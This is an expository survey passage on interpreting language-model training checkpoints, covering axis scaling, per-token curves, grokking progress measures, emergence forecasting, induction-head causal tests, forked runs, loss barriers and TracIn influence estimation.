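$$a(t) = 1 - e^{-t/\tau}$$

With $\tau$ = 10,000 steps, the score is 0.01 at step 100, 0.10 at step 1,000, 0.63 at step 10,000 and almost exactly 1 at step 100,000. Against ordinary steps, this curve rises fastest at the very beginning and then slows down. On a logarithmic axis, it stays near zero for a long stretch, climbs steeply and levels off, much like a step. Its slope there is

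$$\frac{da}{d\ln t} = \frac{t}{\tau}\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

which is greatest at $t = \tau$. A reader would probably date the "transition" to step 10,000, although nothing special happens then.

A linear axis can mislead in the other direction. Steps 500 to 2,000 of a Pythia run take up about 1% of the axis, so anything the model learns during those steps looks like a vertical line at the left edge. Plotting the curve on both linear and logarithmic axes takes no extra measurement. A change that lasts 1,000 steps around step 50,000 will look sharp on either one.

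### Sharp changes under continuous scores

Changing the score doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 paper, tested intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. The last two measures give partial credit, so they would have shown any earlier progress on those questions. The improvement could still have begun when the model learned to answer with a letter.

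The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the rule that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. The rule divides the total rise in score by the square root of the median squared step between neighbouring models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the result is 85/10 = 8.5. This is below the threshold for emergence, even though the last step is plainly a jump.

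*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small addition models trained with different random seeds, scoring each by its highest loss on any token of the correct answer. Although this measure is continuous, the models fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly between good and bad. If a researcher trains only one model of each size, an apparent jump between two sizes may therefore partly reflect which cluster each model fell into.

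*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change sharply at the same point in training. These measures overlap, since word length and vocabulary both depend on which words the model writes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet has a general way to tell which jumps reflect a change in the model's mechanisms.

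### Jumps that averages hide

Conversely, a smooth loss curve can be the result of many sudden changes. A model might learn 1,000 separate skills, each within 100 steps, at times spread evenly over 100,000 steps. If each skill lowers the average loss by a thousandth of the total fall, the average curve will look almost straight even though the model learned each skill abruptly.

The simplest remedy is to plot a separate curve for each token. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models of 124 million parameters with different seeds and saved 222 checkpoints of each. They measured surprisal, the loss in base-two logarithms, on one million tokens of text that the models had not trained on. To reduce noise, they fitted each token's curve with a smoothed line of 25 segments. They then computed several summaries, including:

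- **Age of acquisition:** when the fitted curve first gets halfway from chance to its lowest point. With 50,000 possible tokens, chance is about 15.6 bits. If a token's lowest surprisal is 3.6 bits, its age of acquisition is the step where the curve first reaches 9.6.
- **Forgettability:** the total of all the rises in the fitted curve. A token whose surprisal falls from 12 bits to 5, rises to 8 and falls to 4 has a forgettability of 3.

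The loss on many individual tokens dropped and rose suddenly in ways that the overall loss did not show. These patterns recurred across runs, and a token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. The models learned frequent tokens earlier and forgot them less.

The order in which the models learned may explain the rises. At around step 1,000, their predictions mostly matched how common each token is. Later, their predictions came to resemble those based on the preceding one token, then two, then three, then four. A common word in an unusual place would therefore get a fairly high probability at first, then a lower one once the model began to use the words before it.

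The fitted curves use logarithmic steps, so some of the drops may look more sudden than they were. But the axis doesn't affect whether a curve rises or falls, so the forgetting is real. All five runs had the same architecture and training schedule, which may explain some of the shared timing.

### Splitting the loss by direction

Even one token's loss can combine several skills. To predict a digit in a sum, a model may need to add two digits and also carry a 1 from the column to the right. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA that tries to separate such skills. It has three steps:

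1. At a series of checkpoints, find the directions in weight space along which the loss curves most strongly, leaving out any already covered. Discard directions along which movement raised the average loss over the whole of training.
2. For each token and each direction, estimate how much of the change in loss came from the weights moving in that direction. Adding these amounts up over training gives one curve per token per direction.
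3. For each direction, group the tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

The main part of the estimate in step 2, for token $x$, direction $b$ and weights $\theta_t$, is

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \times \langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along $b$. If the slope is 3 and the weights move by −0.1, this movement lowers the loss by 0.3. POLCA adds a correction for curvature.

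One test of POLCA used a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers, where the skills needed for each digit were already known. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely sorted them by digit position. Even in the group with the most carrying, only 51% of tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in POLCA's best group. POLCA had more chances to produce a pure group, because it makes a new set of groups for each of up to 50 directions. Still, it didn't take a long search, since the second direction alone gave a group with 90%.

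About 36% of the POLCA groups had their sharpest change after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. None of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that they could describe by one or two parts of speech. One group was the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. These results are harder to check than the arithmetic ones because nobody has a list of the skills the model learned.

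A sharp change along one direction also doesn't mean the model's predictions changed sharply. If movement along one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.3 while movement along another raises it by 0.3, the token's loss doesn't change. The curves depend on which directions the researcher chooses, and Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice as an open question. POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, and they have tested it only on small models.

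### Dividing a run into hidden states

The hidden Markov model that van der Wal and colleagues fitted to Pythia's weights follows a method from *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Hu and colleagues computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and put them on a common scale. In a hidden Markov model, a run is always in one of a few states, each with typical values for the statistics and fixed probabilities of moving to other states. Fitting the model to many runs produces a map of the routes that training can take.

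They made such a map for 40 small transformers with different seeds that learned addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from 0 when they reach 113. Some runs went directly from the initial state to the one where they generalised, while others went through one or two more states and took thousands of epochs longer. Early in training, the norm of the weights fell moderately in the fast runs and either less or more than that in the slow runs.

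The extra states, which Hu and colleagues call detours, depended on how they set up the training. Adding layer normalisation (a rescaling step) and using smaller batches made the transformers learn about 30 times faster, and all the runs then took the same route. When they removed two stabilising components from an image classifier, its runs, which had all followed one route, split between a fast route and a slow one.

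The time a run spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in how long the addition models took to generalise. Part of this is true almost by definition, because a run that generalises late must spend longer in the earlier states. Hu and colleagues say they are not forecasting.

The map is also weak evidence that training has abrupt phases. A hidden Markov model assigns every checkpoint to a state, so it would divide even a steady drift into separate states. Hidden Markov models are better suited to comparing runs. For example, *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses one fixed set of five states to compare how long language models spend in each when their training data is ordered differently.

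### Grokking, step by step

Knowing exactly which mechanism to look for helps you tell whether a model's internals changed before its behaviour did. The best-understood case is grokking, the long delay between memorising and generalising. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that a small transformer had learned, then followed it through training.

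The task was again addition modulo 113, and the transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training example right, but it did badly on the other pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

The finished network treats numbers as angles, a little like positions on a clock face. For a frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The network then does three things:

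1. It turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of $w(a+b)$, using identities such as $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

Because angles repeat after a full turn, the network needs no separate step to reduce the sum modulo 113. For example, the sum of 100 and 50 is 150, which has the same angle as 37, the correct answer.

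One frequency would not separate the answers clearly. With $k = 14$ alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

Ablations supported this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss significantly. Keeping only the parts the algorithm needs lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful.

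### The two progress measures

A progress measure is an internal measure that rises or falls gradually as a mechanism forms. Nanda and colleagues defined two:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the general algorithm improves.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples after removing those five frequencies. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies and should survive this. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm for examples it had memorised.

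Applied to the checkpoints, these measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary loss | Progress measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling |

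For about 8,000 epochs, then, the general algorithm was growing while the ordinary loss curves showed nothing.

Competition between the algorithm and memorisation helps explain why gradual growth ended in a sudden gain. On a pair the network has never seen, the algorithm supports the right answer, but leftovers from memorisation can support a wrong one. As an illustration, suppose memorisation adds 10 to the score of one wrong answer and the algorithm adds $g$ to the score of the right one. Ignoring all other answers, the network gives the right answer a probability of

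$$\frac{1}{1+e^{10-g}}$$

As $g$ rises in equal steps from 4 to 8, 12 and 16, this probability rises from 0.002 to 0.12, 0.88 and 0.998. Most of the increase occurs as the algorithm overtakes memorisation.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the loss in this example would fall steadily from the start, whereas the real test loss stayed flat and then dropped. The other part is weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. While memorisation still helps on the training examples, the gradient keeps rebuilding the weights that memorisation uses. Once the algorithm can handle those examples alone, little opposes the decay. In this experiment, weights with no gradient shrink by 0.1% per epoch and halve about every 700 epochs. The sum of the squared weights did fall sharply during cleanup.

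The useful circuit formed gradually and well before the behaviour changed, while the model lost its memorisation faster and at the same time as the jump. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or another form of regularisation. The gap between training and test loss also disappeared with enough training data.

Language models usually train on far more data than the models in grokking experiments, and repeat it much less. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the quantitative results from grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

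### Learning facts after a plateau

A study of factual recall comes closer to ordinary language modelling. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 44 million parameters on short biographies of invented people. Each person had six facts, such as a birthplace and an employer. The models had to predict these facts in sentences with new wording, so remembering a whole training sentence wasn't enough.

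They compared the loss with the lowest loss a model could reach without knowing anything about particular people. If people were spread evenly across 200 cities, for instance, this baseline for predicting the city would be $\ln 200$, about 5.3. The models quickly reached this baseline, stayed there for a long time and then gradually learned facts about individuals. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

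During the plateau, the models attended more and more to the person's name when they were about to state a fact. To test whether this attention mattered, Zucchet and colleagues saved checkpoints of one model and trained new models from scratch with its attention patterns in place of their own. The new models learned faster with patterns from late in the plateau than with earlier ones, and had no plateau with patterns from after it. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the model was then attending to the kind of fact and not to the name.

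This is much better evidence than timing alone. If better attention patterns remove the plateau, the plateau can't be only because the model needs to see each person several times. The experiment replaced all the attention patterns together, so it doesn't prove that attention to names was the only part that mattered.

Researchers have found a similar order in grammar learning, where attention to sentence structure appears before the gain on a grammar test. In these cases, part of the mechanism changed first. This doesn't show whether anyone could have used the earlier change to predict the later gain.

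### Most early warnings come from hindsight

The progress measures for grokking are not forecasts, although a course page from the Bau Lab tells students that tracking the circuits could predict grokking 2,000 epochs early. Nanda and colleagues say that they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen. They also took the five key frequencies from the finished network, so someone watching a new run at epoch 5,000 would not have them. Nor would that person know how low the restricted loss must go before test accuracy rises.

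Barez and colleagues report that nearly all evidence for early warning comes from researchers studying the finished mechanism, designing a measure for it and applying that measure to earlier checkpoints. This shows that a sign was present, which is necessary for a warning but not sufficient. If researchers look only at runs where the ability appeared, they can't tell how often the same sign appears without the ability following. And if they try many measures and keep the one that rose earliest, some of its lead will be due to chance.

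Some work on grokking now tests predictions on runs that weren't used for fitting. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) fits two constants in one training setup and uses them to predict the delay for 46 runs in 14 other setups. One version of its formula needs only these constants and a value measured early in training. Another uses a value that exists only after grokking is complete, so the paper rightly treats that version as a baseline for comparison.

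*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tested a grokking alarm on 17 new runs, of which five grokked. The alarm came about 574 steps before grokking, but the uncertainty ranged from 2,426 steps before to 226 steps after. With only five positive cases, the alarm's lead time is hard to estimate.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) suggests that if its measure stops falling, the model is unlikely to grok and more training is probably pointless. Checking this would require continuing some of those runs, because a run that looks stuck may only be slow.

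### Forecasts made from earlier information

Memorisation of training text is a clearer case of forecasting. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which sequences a large Pythia model would memorise, using smaller models or the large model's own early checkpoints. The large models had already been trained, but the predictions used only information that a developer could have had before training finished.

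They put recall ahead of precision because a missed sequence can do more harm than a false alarm. Suppose the final model memorises 1,000 sequences, and the forecast flags 800, of which 600 are correct. Its precision is 75% (600 of 800) and its recall is 60% (600 of 1,000). The 400 missed sequences could include private information that a very expensive model then repeats, whereas a false alarm may only waste a cheap trial run.

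Forecasts of whole abilities are rarer. Barez and colleagues describe a method that fine-tunes small models on the target task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. Measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data made it possible to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. The method doesn't predict when the ability will appear during a single training run.

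### What a prospective test requires

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, set out to predict the timing within a run. The ability was continuing a repeated sequence, and the early sign was a head that attends to the previous token, which earlier research had identified as a building block of that ability. The study shows what a fair test needs:

1. **A fixed definition of the event.** Howe counted the ability as present when repetition improved the model's predictions by at least 2 units of loss at two evaluations in a row. An earlier definition, half of each run's own maximum, failed when one run had an extreme value late in training. It also requires knowing the maximum, which nobody does during the run.
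2. **A fixed alarm.** The alarm went off when the head's score reached 0.10.
3. **Runs where the ability can't appear.** Howe trained some models on text without repetition and others with a single layer, which is too few for this mechanism. Any alarm in these runs is false.
4. **Lead time as well as accuracy.** A rule that detects the event as it happens can look very accurate and give no warning.
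5. **New runs after every choice is final.** Otherwise, the researcher can adjust the rule until it fits.

The main experiment used 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. They acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Their alarms went off in almost the same order as they acquired the ability (rank correlation 0.977), typically 975 steps beforehand. A rule based on training loss had the same correlation but gave only 50 steps of warning.

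Howe then committed to a forecast that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. It did so in all ten new runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language. The six runs where the ability couldn't appear produced no false alarms.

These results are good, but the samples are small. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%, and zero false alarms in six runs are compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%. The 30 original runs were also similar enough that always guessing step 6,525 would have been wrong by at most 875 steps, though Howe's forecasts were considerably more precise.

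Howe also tried to break the rule. In a language where attention to the previous token is useful for another reason, the alarm went off in all ten runs where the ability could not appear. Also requiring an early behavioural sign removed those false alarms. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the event, so the fixed forecast no longer worked. Howe replaced it with a ratio that places the event at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, and this held in five new runs at another learning rate.

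An earlier part of the study, on grokking, had similar failures. The forecaster that best avoided false alarms gave 10,400 steps of warning in ordinary runs but none when Howe changed how the weights could grow. Another measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in new runs and turned out to detect mostly which training method Howe had used.

Public checkpoints from Pythia and OLMo 2 show that the early sign came before the ability, but they are too widely spaced to show how long before. In the Pythia models that Howe examined, the sign was already visible at about 1 billion tokens, and the ability appeared by the next checkpoint used, at about 2 billion. OLMo 2 showed the sign without the ability at 1 billion tokens, but the next checkpoint was at 21 billion. PolyPythias has ten runs of each model size but no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so differences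 of a few hundred steps between seeds would not show up there.

The method also depends on knowing the mechanism in advance. Howe knew which head to watch because other researchers had already analysed the internals of finished models with the same ability. For an ability that no model has yet shown, a developer would first have to guess which internal change comes before it.

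## Does a difference between checkpoints show what caused it?

In Howe's experiments, attention to the previous token was a useful warning sign of a later ability, but one change can come before another without causing it. Researchers who compare checkpoints can make three different claims about a component and a behaviour, and each needs its own evidence. Here they are for induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences:

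| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appeared together | Closely spaced checkpoints from several runs |
| The model uses induction heads for in-context learning at step 50,000 | Ablation at step 50,000, compared with ablation of random heads |
| The model learned in-context learning because induction heads formed | Training runs in which researchers prevent, delay or speed up the heads' formation, with a control for the side effects |

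Ablating a finished model can miss something that mattered earlier in training, as with the class-selective neurons. It can also overstate how much the model needed a particular component to learn an ability. Even if removing a head destroys the ability, another head might have learned the same function had the first one never formed.

### The original case for induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. To identify induction heads, the researchers gave each model a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it. If the sequence contains "lamp seven", then when "lamp" comes up again, an induction head attends to "seven" and raises its probability. Because the tokens are random, phrases memorised from the training data don't help.

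The mechanism usually uses two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the activation at "seven" records that "lamp" came before. The second, the induction head, matches the current "lamp" with that record and copies "seven" to the output.

They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late in a text than near the start:

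$$\text{score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Here $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens. The score was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion and then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. During the same period, induction heads formed and the training loss had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

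The changes in individual predictions also fitted the explanation. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues were cautious about inferring a cause from the timing. They had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, which makes a coincidence less surprising. The models might also have learned at that point to combine the outputs of different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. Induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning would then share a cause, and the heads might account for only part of the improvement.

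### Moving the transition

To go beyond timing, they changed the architecture. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a vector for the current token, called the query, with a vector for each available token, called the key. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the preceding token. In the "smeared key" architecture, each head $h$ can mix that information in directly:

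$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + (1-\sigma(\alpha^h))\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Here $k_j^h$ is the key at position $j$, and $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. If it is 0.7, the new key is 70% the token's own key and 30% the previous token's. Induction then needs only one layer. As they had predicted, one-layer models now acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

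This is better evidence than the shared window, because the researchers moved the transition themselves. But smeared keys give every head access to the previous token, which also helps with other things, such as joining the pieces of a word that spans several tokens. The experiment therefore shows that easy access to the previous token brings the improvement forward, but not that induction heads are the only reason. Olsson and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions about large models from this experiment.

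Their ablations showed that small models without MLPs used induction heads for nearly all their in-context learning, from the start of the transition to the end of training. They ran no ablations on their largest models. Later researchers added controls. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on an artificial prediction task, removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while removing the same number of other heads did little harm. Removing the induction heads from a 3-billion-parameter model made it much worse, but it stayed above chance.

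Removing only the strongest induction head gives weaker results. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared this with removing each of 24 random heads. Removing the induction head did significantly more damage in three small models, including two from Pythia, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did as much damage as removing the induction head, or more.

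### Holding parts of the network fixed

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) explain why removing one head can mislead. They trained a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Each sequence contained two labelled images of handwritten characters and a third, unlabelled image of one of those characters. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to label the third image by copying the right label from the context.

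The model first learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy then rose quickly to nearly 100% as several induction heads formed in the second layer. In the finished model, removing any head except the strongest had almost no effect, and removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. But with only the strongest second-layer head left on, accuracy was still about 98%. The heads' contributions added up, and the weaker ones together could make up for the loss of the strongest, so a researcher who removed one head at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

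To test whether the model needed several heads to learn, Singh and colleagues retrained it from the same initial weights with only one second-layer head active throughout. They did this once for each of the eight heads. All eight retrained models learned the task almost perfectly, although the transition came later. The extra heads therefore sped up learning but weren't necessary for it, which ablating heads in the finished model could not have shown.

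They also used a method called clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values during training. By giving the network a working version of one part of the mechanism from the start, they could watch the rest being learned. Their results suggest that the sudden transition comes from three parts that depend on one another:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies its information forward.
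2. The induction head matches the current token with that information.
3. The induction head copies the correct label to the output.

A simple model shows why such parts can produce a sudden change. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Gradient descent then increases $a$ at a rate of $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three strengths are 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1 and $a$ is still 0.1, the rate is 0.9, about 90 times as fast. Each part learns slowly while the others are weak, and all three speed up as they grow.

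The real network behaved similarly. When the researchers supplied the previous-token head's output, the transition took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except copying, the loss fell smoothly with no sudden transition. They could also explain delays, as using more kinds of character slowed the matching and using more labels slowed the copying.

This is direct evidence about how the ability was learned, because the researchers changed one part during training and observed the effect on the rest. However, the network was tiny and could only solve its task by copying from the context. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a similarly simplified setting and found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would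 make the head take about four times as long to form.

### Removing the reason to copy

Language models can also learn tasks whose answers don't appear in the context. For example, the answer after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" is "Cairo". Fully trained models rely mainly on function-vector heads for this, but many of those heads start out as induction heads, so models might still need the induction stage to learn such tasks.

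*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a training method called HAPAX, which leaves a token out of the loss if it has already appeared after the same preceding token earlier in the context. Those tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. HAPAX excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

They trained billion-parameter models from scratch with Pythia's settings, one normally and one with HAPAX. By step 5,000, the normal model completed repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the HAPAX model with 13.3%. A control model that left out the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%. HAPAX therefore weakened copying because of which tokens it excluded rather than how many it excluded.

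The sudden transition disappeared too. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%. On repeated random text, these heads put most of their attention on the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. Only one head in the HAPAX model passed 80%, and it developed gradually.

The models nevertheless learned tasks that can't be solved by copying, and at about the same time. Across 34 such tasks, accuracy was 20.6% for the normal model and 19.5% for the HAPAX model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded the cases where it did, the normal model scored 15.1% and the HAPAX model 22.1%.

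They also recalculated the score based on the 50th and 500th tokens, using only tokens that copying couldn't predict, and the normal model no longer improved suddenly. The jump that Olsson and colleagues saw therefore seems to have been mostly an improvement in copying, which occurs often enough in ordinary text to dominate the average.

These results are good evidence that models don't need the sudden formation of many strong induction heads to learn other tasks from examples. Induction may still play a part, since HAPAX weakened copying without eliminating it. Accuracy was low on many of the tasks, and the main comparison used one seed, although two further seeds and a larger model gave similar results.

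Even copying may not depend on ordinary induction heads if a model has another way to do it. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a dedicated copying component. In one test, the rest of the network had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in standard models, yet the models with this component copied better.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a related division within ordinary models. Some induction heads copy individual tokens, while others copy whole words and matter for tasks such as translation. Removing the token-level heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied exactly. The claim that induction heads cause in-context learning is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies which heads and which kind of learning.

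### Suppressing attention to grammar

Grammar learning is a harder case because preventing the internal change does damage the ability, but encouraging the change doesn't improve it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In such models, some attention heads come to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The paper calls this syntactic attention structure.

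It appeared suddenly, at the start of a steep fall in loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, the models improved sharply on BLiMP, a test that pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. To find out whether the first change caused the second, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j)$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss on hidden words, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the highest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. These are the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and chance on BLiMP is 0.50:

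| Training | Loss on hidden words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training prevented the sharp improvement in grammar, which supports a causal link. But the suppressed models still achieved about 70% of the normal models' gain over chance on BLiMP, so they must have represented some grammar in another way. Rewarding syntactic attention didn't raise the BLiMP score and made the models worse overall. Among normally trained models with different seeds, those with more syntactic attention weren't better at grammar either.

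Briefly suppressing syntactic attention slightly lowered the final loss, though this advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which the models learn earlier when syntactic attention is suppressed. The suppressed models' loss dropped suddenly at around step 6,000, well before the usual transition. Ending the suppression during that drop produced the worst models, so the effect of an intervention can depend heavily on when it ends.

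The penalty may also remove more than a grammatical structure. Grammatically related words, such as "drink" and "coffee", often help to predict each other for reasons other than grammar. A model that can't attend strongly from one to the other loses that information too. Penalising attention between equally informative but grammatically unrelated words would help to separate these effects.

### Forked runs

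Preventing a structure from the start affects all later training. Researchers can test a narrower change by forking a run. They make two or more copies of one checkpoint and continue training them with a single difference, such as the learning rate or one part of the data. The copies share the same history up to the fork, so that history can't explain any later difference between them.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a batch of medical text at step 50,000 taught a model to give more cautious advice. To test this, the researcher can train two copies from a checkpoint saved just before that step, one on the original data and the other on the same data with the medical text replaced by other text of equal length. If only the first becomes more cautious, the medical text is the likely cause. To check that the difference isn't due to chance, the researcher also needs several copies that differ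 only in the order of their data. The two original copies should restart in the same way. Restarting without the optimiser state will disturb both, but it won't by itself favour either one.

A fork shows the effect of the factor that differed, but not how that factor changed the model internally. The medical text might have created a new feature or strengthened an old one. One way to find out would be to clamp that feature in one branch.

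### What a loss barrier means

Researchers can also compare the weights at the ends of two branches. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the two sets of weights, and mix them in different proportions:

$$w_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,w_A + \alpha\,w_B$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from one model to the other. The researcher measures the loss at several points along the line. If it rises well above the losses at the two ends, there is a loss barrier between the models. Otherwise, the models have linear mode connectivity.

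*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) applied this test to copies of a network made at various points in training and then trained on the data in different orders. For standard image classifiers, copies made after an early stage of training usually ended up with no barrier between them. After that stage, the order of the data no longer determined which connected region the network reached. Repeating the test from successive checkpoints can therefore show roughly when that region is settled.

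A barrier doesn't prove that two models behave differently. Take a network with one input $x$ and two weights:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_1 x) + \text{ReLU}(w_2 x)$$

With weights of 1 and −1, the output is the absolute value of $x$. Swapping the weights to −1 and 1 doesn't change the output. But halfway between the two models, both weights are 0, so the output is always 0. The models behave identically, and there is a barrier between them only because their two neurons are swapped. Even when the straight path between two models has a barrier, a curved path may avoid it.

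The absence of a barrier doesn't prove that two models behave alike, either. The loss is an average over the test data, so a difference that affects one prompt in a million would hardly change it. Two branches could have no barrier between them on ordinary text and still respond differently to a rare kind of harmful request.

### Adding up influence over checkpoints

Forking a run for every training example would take far too much compute. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which instead uses saved checkpoints to estimate how much the loss on a test example fell in total over all the times the model trained on a particular training example.

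If the model trains on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, its weights move by $-\eta\,\nabla L(z)$, where $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$. For a small step, the loss on a test example $z'$ then falls by about $\eta\,\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z')$. Computing this at every step would take too long, so the usual version adds it up over the saved checkpoints $c$:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_c \eta_c\,\nabla L(w_c, z)\cdot\nabla L(w_c, z')$$

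A positive total means training on $z$ probably helped the model predict $z'$, and a negative total means it probably did harm. Suppose the dot products at three checkpoints are 3, 1 and −2, and the learning rates are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01. The total is 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.38, so the example helped overall. Someone who used only the last checkpoint would get −0.02 and conclude that the example did harm. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save computation.

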